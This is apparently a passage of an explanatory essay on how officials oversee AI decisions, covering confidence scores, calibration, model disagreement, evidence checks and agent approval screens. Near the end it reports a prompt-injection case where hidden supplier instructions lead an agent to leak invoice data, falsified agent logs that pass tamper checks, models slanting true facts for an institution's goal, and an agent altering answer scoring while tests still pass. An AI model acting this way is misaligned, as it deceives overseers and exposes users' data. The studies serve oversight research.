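An official who learned to rely on a 98% confidence score from one of these models could be wrong to rely on the same score from another. Some models give accurate scores. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test using multiple-choice questions, two models gave more accurate probabilities than the human tester. But agencies may struggle to find out how accurate a particular model's scores are. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model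 families and found that none reported calibration.

Stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked their small models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer would lose points. The three measures barely correlated. Most of the numbers were 90 or higher, but even then the models passed on about 27% of the questions.

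Training can make a model's stated confidence better or worse calibrated. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, can make calibration worse. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained to improve its calibration had low confidence in most of its wrong answers.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the most common answer appears. If a model calls a claim improper in eight runs out of ten, the score is 80%. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models that write out their reasoning before answering. For the same number of runs, agreement was generally worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but averaging the two worked better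 than either. With only two runs, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.84 in mathematics, compared with 0.71 for confidence stated once. In law it reached only 0.65, up from 0.57, so it would be a poor guide to whether a legal claim is correct.

Agreement can also be misleading when a model repeats the same mistake. *Beyond accuracy* had GPT-4o sort 1,199 parliamentary questions by topic, using eight versions of the instructions. In 191 cases, all eight versions gave the same topic, but human coders had chosen a different one. The coders may have been wrong in some of these cases, but the eight answers came from the same model, so they don't count as independent opinions.

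Entropy is a related measure of how widely a model's answers are spread. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each answer, summed over all possible answers. Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same answer and highest when every answer is equally likely. Language models can express one answer in many ways, so a variant called semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning. For example, it would count "The wages were not declared" and "the claimant failed to report earnings" as one answer. Entropy is not a probability of being right, so an official can't compare it directly with a 90% threshold.

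Developers can also read the probability that a model assigns to the word or code giving its answer. *Beyond accuracy* did this for the eight versions. The share of outputs scoring below 0.99 ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across them, although they were almost equally accurate. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the procedure may have read the probability before the model reached its final answer. An official could not tell from the score whether this had happened.

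### Equally accurate models can disagree

As with the estimates for ovarian tumours, a score depends on which model the agency uses. Two models can give different scores even when they make the same yes-or-no predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) constructs two such models, one of which gives a case a risk of 9.3% and the other 40.0%. In real data on breast cancer, 35.3% of the risk estimates could move by at least 20 percentage points between models of nearly equal quality. This share can differ between groups. In data on rearrest, it was 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans.

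Two calibrated models can give the same person different scores. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes an insurer estimating the chance that a woman called Alice will die within a year. The insurer could compare her with people of her age, people with her blood pressure or people in her job, and each group might have a different death rate. No data can show which rate is Alice's own, because she lives through the year only once.

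*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling the organisations that use a system how much similar models disagree about each person. The conflict ratio is the share of comparably accurate models that give the minority answer. If 150 out of 200 models flag a claim and 50 do not, the ratio is 0.25, and the maximum is 0.5. Developers have to vary the training data as well as the settings when building these models. In a simulation where half the cases were effectively coin tosses, models trained on the same data agreed far too often.

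Roth and colleagues argue that developers should treat large disagreements between models as a fault to repair. Suppose one model gives a large group of claims an average score of 70%, another gives the same group 40%, and investigators find that 45% are improper. The first model is wrong about that group, and its developers can lower those scores and look for the next disagreement. Each correction makes a model more accurate, so the process eventually ends with the two models agreeing about almost everyone. This process needs data on outcomes, and two models that agree can still both be wrong. For the few people on whom the models still differ, Roth and colleagues suggest consulting a panel of experts or using the more favourable prediction. An official reviewing a single file can't carry out this repair, but a conflict ratio would at least show that the score was in dispute.

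### Ranges and prediction sets

A system could show a range instead of a single score. Watson-Daniels and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest estimates that models performing almost equally well give for the same person. If the threshold is 90% and the range is 50% to 85%, every estimate falls below the threshold, so the benefits official would pay whichever model was used. A range of 70% to 95% crosses the threshold, so the decision would depend on the choice of model.

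A prediction set is a list of the answers the system can't rule out at a chosen error rate. Developers usually produce one with a method called conformal prediction. They might take 1,000 past claims for which investigators established why the claim didn't match the payroll record, and look up the score the system gave the true explanation each time. Then they find the cutoff that 90% of those scores reach. For a new claim, the system lists every explanation whose score reaches the cutoff. If new claims resemble the old ones, the list will contain the true explanation about 90% of the time, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

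For the flagged claim, the list might contain "undeclared wages" and "wages of another person with the same name". This would be more useful than the 80% alone, because it gives the official something to check. But it would not show which explanation was more likely, so the official couldn't apply the cost threshold. The 90% is also an average over all claims, and the lists could be wrong much more often for an unusual group, such as people with several employers. If the developers had not included name mix-ups as a possible explanation, it could never appear on the list, even when it was correct.

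## Do people decide better when they see a confidence score?

In most experiments, showing people a confidence score affects when they follow a system, but often doesn't make their decisions more accurate. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early example of this, in which 72 online workers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. After making a prediction, each worker could keep it or use an AI's prediction instead. Half of the workers saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

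Workers who didn't see the score used the AI's prediction about equally often regardless of its confidence. Workers who saw the score used the prediction more when the AI's confidence was above 80%, even if they had to choose without knowing what the AI had predicted. But seeing the score didn't significantly change the accuracy of their final answers. With only 36 workers on each side of the comparison, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

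Interpreting this result requires distinguishing trust, agreement and accuracy. Trust is what people think of a system, which researchers often measure by asking for a rating. Agreement is how often the final decision matches the system's output, and accuracy is how often that decision is right. Zhang and colleagues measured trust by agreement and switching, so their result is that the confidence score changed when workers agreed with the AI but did not make them right more often.

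### Why following the score may not help

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the workers and the AI found the same cases difficult. When the AI was confident, most workers had already reached the same answer, so they gained little by switching. When the AI was unsure, the workers' answers were no better than the AI's. The workers were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence.

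Suppose a benefits office uses a system that correctly decides 95% of the claims it scores at 95% confidence and 60% of those it scores at 60%, with equal numbers of each. An official who always follows the system will be right 77.5% of the time. If the official can judge the low-confidence claims with 75% accuracy, deciding those personally and following the system on the rest raises overall accuracy to 85%. But if the official is right on only 55% of them, the same strategy lowers overall accuracy to 75%. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both cases, but they help only if the official is more accurate than the system on the low-confidence claims.

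Zhang and colleagues hid marital status from one version of the AI and told the workers using it that they had information the AI lacked. This made no significant difference to how often the workers used the AI's predictions. However, the AI was 83% accurate without marital status and 84% accurate with it, so the extra information was of little use. An official who has talked to the claimant or seen a new document may know something much more useful.

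Later studies have also had mixed results. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Tschandl and colleagues in which medical diagnoses were more accurate when the AI's assistance included confidence scores. But Nizri and colleagues describe an experiment by Barbosa and colleagues in which people classified pictures of animals, and showing them the model's probabilities did not significantly improve their judgement of when to trust the model. It sometimes made them more sceptical, especially when the animals were hard to tell apart.

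### Does better calibration change what people do?

Nizri and colleagues tested whether people act differently when a system's probabilities are better calibrated. They showed 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people played loan officers and saw a borrower's details, then the system's estimate of the chance of repayment. These numbers are technically risk scores rather than confidence scores.

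Calibration alone changed neither how much trust people reported nor how closely their actions followed the scores. This is not very surprising, because the calibration method left cases in nearly the same order. Someone who becomes more likely to cancel as the forecast rises will behave much the same if every forecast shifts a little.

The researchers then adjusted the scores for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The theory describes the perceived probability as:

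w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability and γ sets the amount of distortion. Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, which makes a stated 90% feel like about 79%. They reverse the distortion by displaying a more extreme number than the true probability.

People's actions followed the calibrated scores more closely after this correction, but their ratings of trust still did not change significantly. The study's main result is about how closely people followed the scores, and it did not report whether they made better decisions. The correction would also be risky for an official who reads the numbers literally. It would display a true probability of 85% as more than 90%, so an official who stops payments at 90% would stop one that should continue.

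Larger errors in calibration can affect the accuracy of people's decisions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people which of three American cities appeared in a photograph. People could change their answers after seeing an AI's suggestion and confidence score. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

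| AI's average confidence | Participants who recognised the AI as over- or underconfident | Gain in accuracy after seeing the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 29% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | Not applicable | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 26% | 7.2 points |

People adopted more wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct ones from the underconfident AI. Most did not notice any problem with the scores. All three groups still improved on their first answers. Because every group saw a score, the experiment can't show whether a poorly calibrated score is worse than none.

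Nizri and colleagues describe work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people decided more accurately when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This could happen if people would otherwise ignore too much good advice. But an agency that exaggerated its confidence scores would also make wrong advice more persuasive, and officials would not have the accurate probability they need to weigh the consequences of a mistake.

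### Rejecting a confident accusation

People don't always follow a system more closely when its confidence is high. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. A fictitious AI lie detector gave a verdict on each account, with one of five levels of confidence. The detector was 89% accurate for some participants and 54% accurate for others, and the researchers told them which.

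Participants recorded their judgments on a scale from −50, for a definite lie, to 50, for a definite truth. The higher the detector's confidence score for a lie, the further their judgments moved from its verdict. Participants with the better detector were worse at separating lies from truths than the detector alone, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.90. With the weaker detector, the difference between 0.57 for participants and 0.54 for the detector was not significant.

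The distance between a participant's answer and the verdict exaggerates how often people rejected the verdict. A participant who agreed with every accusation but always answered −20 would be 25 points away from a very confident verdict of −45 and only 15 points away from a hesitant verdict of −5. The same would be true of verdicts that an account was truthful, but people's distance from those verdicts did not vary significantly with confidence. People therefore seem to have resisted confident accusations in particular.

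Participants in this experiment had no reason to give extra weight to accusations shown with high confidence. The researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so a high-confidence verdict was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. With the better detector, participants lost accuracy because they overturned too many verdicts of any kind.

Loconte and colleagues suggest that people generally assume others are honest and worry about accusing someone falsely. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also moved further from its verdicts. An official reviewing a fraud flag might be similarly reluctant to accuse someone, which would protect some honest claimants but also lead the official to reject correct flags. If the threshold for stopping payments already accounts for the harm of a false accusation, officials who also lower their estimate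 of the probability of fraud because they dislike accusing people count that harm twice.

### Confidence expressed in words

Language models can express confidence in ordinary phrases, which people understand but do not always interpret the same way. According to the research reviewed in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people largely agree on the meaning of "very likely" and "unlikely". They disagree most about "possible", which some read as close to 0% and others as close to 50%.

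Small differences in wording can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% when it began "I'm pretty confident it's", although most speakers would use these phrases interchangeably. The rates were 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". If a developer worded the same score as "pretty confident" instead of "pretty sure", people would rely on the answer much more often.

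Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people judge a model's answers from its wording. The 301 participants read answers from older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the models' usual explanations scored about 0.6.

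The researchers then had the models include "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" in their responses. When the researchers selected responses in which these words matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising a correct answer.

Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model would have been right 39% of the time. They could recognise that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace it with a better one.

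In another experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a language model. When the model expressed uncertainty in words, particularly in the first person, people were less likely to accept its wrong answers, and their own answers were more accurate. Such a warning can help if the person has a better answer or can find one.

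### How confidence spreads to the overseer

Overseers' own confidence can also change after they work with a system. This matters because people who feel unsure are more likely to accept a system's advice, and those who feel sure are more likely to override it. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), the same group that ran the city-photo experiment, studied this effect with the income task. They had 270 people make 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and had an average confidence of 80.4%, while the participants were right about 64% of the time without it.

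While they worked with the AI, participants' average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's. When they worked alone again, it remained closer than at the start, although their accuracy had not changed. This happened even among participants who only watched the AI decide. Telling people after each case whether they had been right reduced the effect. Every group saw the AI's confidence, so some of the change may have come from practice, but some people who had started out more confident than the AI became less confident.

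Most participants started out overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its 80% confidence took them further from their actual accuracy. More confident participants initially tended to be slightly more accurate, but this relationship disappeared after they worked with the AI. An official whose confidence had shifted towards a system's in this way would find it harder to recognise when to ask a colleague for help.

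*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's confidence in their decisions was about 0.25 points higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Their confidence differed by only about 0.14 points between cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong. People's confidence therefore followed the AI's certainty somewhat more closely than the quality of its advice.

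### Can people learn to read the scores?

Defenders of confidence scores can reply that many of these failures come from bad scores or untrained users. After their city-photo experiment, Li and colleagues argued that the fundamental solution is to calibrate the scores and that, until that happens, people should know when a system is miscalibrated.

Developers can reduce some faults in the scores. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. Asking a model to assess its answer as if the user had written it significantly reduced this overconfidence, without further training. But poor calibration can't explain Zhang and colleagues' result, because their scores closely matched the AI's actual accuracy.

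The learning experiment by Li and Steyvers is a better test of the claim about untrained users. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgment was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the scores meant. The AI was right half the time.

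| How confidence related to accuracy | Correct judgments in first 10 trials | Correct judgments in last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a wrong answer was likelier | 42% | 69% |

Participants in the overconfident group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. Reversed scores were much harder to learn, and 44% of the participants who saw them never became reliably better than chance. People can evidently learn that a system's confidence scores are too high, but many struggle to learn that high confidence means an answer is more likely to be wrong.

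Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

In this formula, c is the confidence the AI states, v is the participant's estimate of the chance that it is right, b is general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the participant responds to differences in its confidence. After each answer, the participant adjusts b and w in proportion to the error in v. For the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from about 0.5 to almost 3. Participants had learned to distrust middling scores and rely more on very high ones. With these averages, a stated confidence of 60% would at first suggest about a 70% chance of being right, but only about 32% by the end, while a stated 90% would go from about 86% to 98%.

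This is good evidence that people can learn to interpret a confidence score, and it took them only about nine minutes. But these scores were exceptionally informative. Someone who knew exactly how they worked could have judged the AI's answers with 97% accuracy, and the scores had an AUROC above 0.99. The best score for legal questions had an AUROC of only 0.65, so people would gain much less from learning to interpret it.

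Ordinary feedback may also be too brief to help. In a further experiment with city photographs, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, then gave them feedback on ten practice cases. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. They adopted fewer wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI but rejected more correct ones, and were no more accurate overall than people in the original experiment. They had come to distrust the AI's answers as well as its scores, although the answers were as accurate as before.

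Some people follow bad advice even after repeated warnings. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned that a language model had argued for a false position four times in a row. It still persuaded them 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer. When they were already very confident, this fell to 21%, which was not significantly above chance. An overseer who knows little about a case may therefore keep relying on a system that has often been wrong.

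An agency could train its officials on closed claims with established outcomes, giving them feedback after each one. The training would have to include difficult claims, because *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' overconfidence increases with difficulty. An official who had practised only on easy claims would trust the scores too much on hard ones. The agency would also need to repeat the training whenever it changed models.

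The participants in the dots experiment had no useful evidence except the score, and a computer could apply the rule they learned without them. If an official has nothing else to go on, even perfect training can make them no more accurate than that rule.

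## When can an overseer check the facts?

Overseers who see the facts can catch mistakes that a confidence score doesn't reveal, such as the use of someone else's payroll record. Fok and Weld argue that information from a system helps to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer.

### Hard to solve, easy to check

Fok and Weld imagine a person who has to say whether a maze has a route from its entrance to its exit. An AI answers yes. With only that answer, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze from scratch. If the AI also draws its route, the person can trace it to check whether it crosses a wall, and has to search for another route only if the AI's route fails.

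Many problems in computer science are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. One is colouring the points of a network with only three colours so that no two linked points match. The time needed to find a colouring may grow exponentially with the size of the network, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link once.

When an overseer can easily check answers, even a system that is usually wrong can help. Fok and Weld describe a person who sorts pictures into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, assisted by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and sort the remaining pictures themselves, which raises their accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

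Some checks can support a system's conclusion but can't disprove it. If a drawn route crosses a wall, the maze may still have a way out. Similarly, if an official finds that the payroll record belongs to someone else, the reason for the flag is gone, but the claim may still be improper.

### Why lists of factors usually fail

A list of influential factors rarely allows this kind of check, because a system's reasons can be plausible or bad whether its answer is right or wrong. An official may find "recent change of address" suspicious, but many honest claimants move house. Even if the factor is irrelevant, the flag may be correct, so the official has to investigate from scratch. Such lists occasionally expose an obvious fault, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung.

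A quotation from a trusted source can pass the test because it can settle the question by itself, like the sentence giving Einstein's birthplace. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same test to AI-written code by asking what an explanation lets a reviewer check that was previously unavailable or took too much work to check. The explanation might direct the reviewer to a claim that two processes can never carry out the same action twice, which the reviewer can then test by running the program.

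Fok and Weld support their theory with 29 tasks from published experiments. In 24 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the AI's recommendation. People and AI together outperformed either alone in only three of those 24, and in those three they also did so when people saw just the recommendation and a confidence score. In all five tasks where explanations did allow verification, people and AI together outperformed either alone.

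The pattern is striking, but it comes from only five tasks, and Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. One of the five tasks comes from Bowman and colleagues. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed their data and concluded that participants probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and followed the model on the rest, without verifying much.

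### When there is nothing to check yet

A judge can't verify a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, but if the judge finds a mistake in the defendant's record, the system can recalculate the forecast. Researchers can also compare thousands of old forecasts with what happened. A calibrated risk score is useful for this kind of forecast because no fact about the individual can replace the score.

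Another person can still examine how the judge used the forecast. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) discusses Virginia, where judges saw a ticked box recommending some nonviolent offenders for alternatives to prison. The risk score behind the recommendation was in the worksheets. Judges did not have to justify following or ignoring the box if the sentence stayed within the guidelines. A study by Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same score.

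Lumbroso proposes that every consequential decision should come with a statement of what would have reversed it, so that someone else can test the reason. The Virginia study doesn't show that this would have narrowed the gap, and Lumbroso accepts that people can invent reasons for a decision they have already made.

### When the overseer lacks expertise or access

Other facts can be checked, but not by the person in charge. Lumbroso had AI systems build a mobile app in a programming language Lumbroso couldn't read. Lumbroso could test whether each function worked, and could read and challenge the reasons for the technical choices, but only a programmer could have verified them. An agency can likewise have the official confirm whose record it is and ask a specialist whether the earnings count under the rules. If the official lacks access rather than expertise, the agency has to give the official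 access to the employer's filings or pass the case to someone who already has it.

Questioning the system is a poor substitute for expertise. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning an older OpenAI model, but the model alone was right 75%. In a second experiment, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

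### When the facts are true but one-sided

A system can also mislead an overseer using only true facts. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 language models 160 scenarios, each with three facts for a decision and three against it. Each model summarised the facts once as a neutral adviser and once for an institution with a goal, such as selling a financial product.

Even with a goal, the models included 98.5% of the unwelcome facts, compared with 99.6% when neutral, but they changed the order and the wording. The share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by about 11 percentage points on average, and all 12 models described the facts in terms that suited the goal. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". An official who only checked that every fact was present and correct would miss these changes.

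The experiment probably understates the problem for long files, because a summary can include all of six facts but has to leave out most of 200 documents. An agency could also have a goal that affects which documents are included. The Dutch tax authorities, for example, had to recover enough money to pay for their own fraud detection.

One remedy is for the official to see evidence for and against each possible explanation, as in evaluative AI. Yin and colleagues suggest that models drawing on different sources could argue for competing hypotheses, which would make the official less dependent on one system's selection of evidence. Recchia and colleagues tested a simple version by showing half of the participants the model's arguments for both answers. These participants were right more often when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

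Contrary evidence chosen by the same system may still be weak, so the official could also read a random sample of the file. If 10 of the 200 documents support the claimant, an official who reads 20 at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one. If only one document does, the chance falls to 10%. Sampling can therefore expose a slanted selection, but it is a poor way to find one decisive document. Asking the claimant is often better, because they may know which document matters.

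### When the record is wrong or out of date

Software can confirm that a quotation matches its source. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) attaches a source location to every claim, retrieves the original and compares the two. It rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve. In one example, it confirms that a user's stored savings goal for a house is $20,000. But the user may have changed their mind since entering that figure, which the comparison would not detect.

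As in the Minab case, the overseer needs the record's date and origin, and a separate source to compare it with. For a payroll entry, the separate source might be a bank statement or a call to the employer. People seem to want this information. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants tried to work out how reliable the documents were, although the researchers had withheld the sources' names.

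An overseer can also check a recommendation more easily if it states the facts it depends on. Lumbroso describes a draft recommendation to turn off a software setting by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the setting had been off by default since 2022, so the project withdrew the recommendation. The collaborator could catch the mistake because the draft depended on a specific claim about the code, which anyone could compare with the current version.

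### When is a check worth making?

Checking takes time, and a score can help an official decide where to spend it. Suppose again that stopping a rightful claim costs 9 units and paying an improper one costs 1, which puts the threshold for stopping at 90%. Without a check, the official chooses whichever action has the lower expected loss. A perfect check removes that loss, so the most it can be worth is:

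value of a perfect check = the smaller of p × C_FN and (1 − p) × C_FP

| Score | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from stopping | Best action without a check | Most a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 8.55 | Pay | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 4.50 | Pay | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.80 | Pay | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | Either | 0.90 |
| 98% | 0.98 | 0.18 | Stop | 0.18 |

If opening and reading the file is equivalent to losing 0.3 units, the official should check claims that score between 30% and about 97%. A check is most valuable at the 90% threshold, where even modest evidence can settle the decision. At 50%, where the system is least certain, the official would need very strong evidence before stopping the payment.

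An unreliable check is worth much less. Suppose an official's check gives the right result 90% of the time, whether or not the claim is proper. At a score of 80%, it reduces the expected loss by 0.54, from 0.80 to 0.26. A check that is right only 70% of the time reduces it by just 0.02. An office that gives untrained staff a file they barely understand may therefore gain almost nothing from the time they spend on it.

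The calculation depends on calibrated scores, and it counts only the harm from wrong decisions. At a score of 98%, the official would stop every payment without looking, and one family in 50 would wrongly lose its money. An office that believes it owes each family a reason may still have to open the file. The calculation also assumes that officials will use the evidence they receive. Many people do at least look at it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that 64% of the 208 participants in the same fact-checking experiment opened both documents for every claim.

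### Approval requests from AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as email and file storage. They often ask a person to approve an action before taking it. Lumbroso points out that several coding agents ask people to approve commands whose consequences they can't realistically assess in the time available.

A request for approval can be accurate in every detail and still omit the important fact. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the full invoice data into a file. It then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the user can detect the problem only by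 finding out how the agent made the file.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
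| Exact details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version quoted the user's restriction, showed the exact action and stated its combined effect, for example that the attachment contained full invoice data. It also linked to the events behind that statement. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them better may have helped too, but the 95% interval for that difference ran from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The statements were always correct in this experiment, but when Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would produce them, it caught only 89% of violations, so reviewers would not have seen some of them.

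The action the agent carries out also has to match the one the person approved. An agent might change a file after the user has reviewed it. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes comparing the approval record with the pending action at the moment of execution. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an example of an email approval that names the recipient and includes a digital fingerprint of the attachment. If the agent alters the attachment, the fingerprint no longer matches.

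The reviewer also needs a reliable record of what the agent has already done. Even a log that nobody can edit may have been false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made the software that runs an agent omit or invent an entry in 28 logs. The software's own tamper check passed all 28, because nobody had changed the logs after it wrote them. Careful reading was also unreliable. In a separate test, panels of three people identified only 37% of altered records by majority vote and wrongly suspected 10% of genuine ones.

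Dai and colleagues had much more success when they kept a second record outside the agent's software. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 genuine records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check in this way. Zhao explains that a second record is necessary because an agent's log looks the same whether the agent left an email out of it or never sent the email. An email server run by another team would show whether the email was sent.

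On long tasks, even a reliable log can contain too much to read. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on logs because of time pressure, fatigue and the amount of information. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues propose software that picks out the agent's important decisions and links each one to its evidence. For example, an agent might change how a program scores answers, which alters the results even though the program still passes its tests. The method helped most of the eight models they tested find such decisions, but the user would still not see any decisions the model missed.

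Another way to reduce the burden is to ask for approval less often. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates when to pause an agent by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to redo work after a mistake. In an experiment with 48 people, pausing at these points took 13.5% less time than checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The calculation minimises time, which suits mistakes that the user can undo. Nobody can recall confidential invoices once an agent has emailed them, so a check before sending may be justified even if it slows the task down.

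## Do people decide better when they see the evidence?

When a system is unsure, people seem to decide better with evidence than with a verdict and a confidence score. The most direct support comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, who gave separate groups of people different parts of the same system's output. The advantage was modest and disappeared as people gained practice.

### Different displays of the same output

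Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority view served as the correct answer.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, copies relevant quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and used the most common verdict. Its confidence score, the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict, was fairly well calibrated.

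The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and people working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people working alone was right 71.3% of the time. An agency that used the AI's confidence to choose which cases people decide would give them cases like these, so Jain and colleagues studied what to show those people.

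The study had ten groups of online workers, with about 72 people in each. One group worked without help from the AI, and each of the other nine saw a different version of its output. Everyone could search the web, so even the unaided group could use evidence they found themselves. The table gives the main results.

| What participants saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
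|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict and confidence score | No clear change | Better than no help | Worse than no help |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | Worse than no help |
| All of these plus the confidence score | No clear change | 84% | Worse than no help |
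| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(One chart caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the statistical appendix uses 67.3%, which also fits the figures for right and wrong verdicts.)

Showing people quotations raised their accuracy by 6 points. The quotations helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also helped when the AI was right, but it made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

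Over-reliance was worst among people who saw the AI's reasoning along with its verdicts. The figures imply that those who saw the reasoning without a confidence score were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, while people working alone were right 61.5% of the time. Adding the score did not prevent over-reliance, even though the display labelled scores in this range as low and warned participants that the AI could be wrong.

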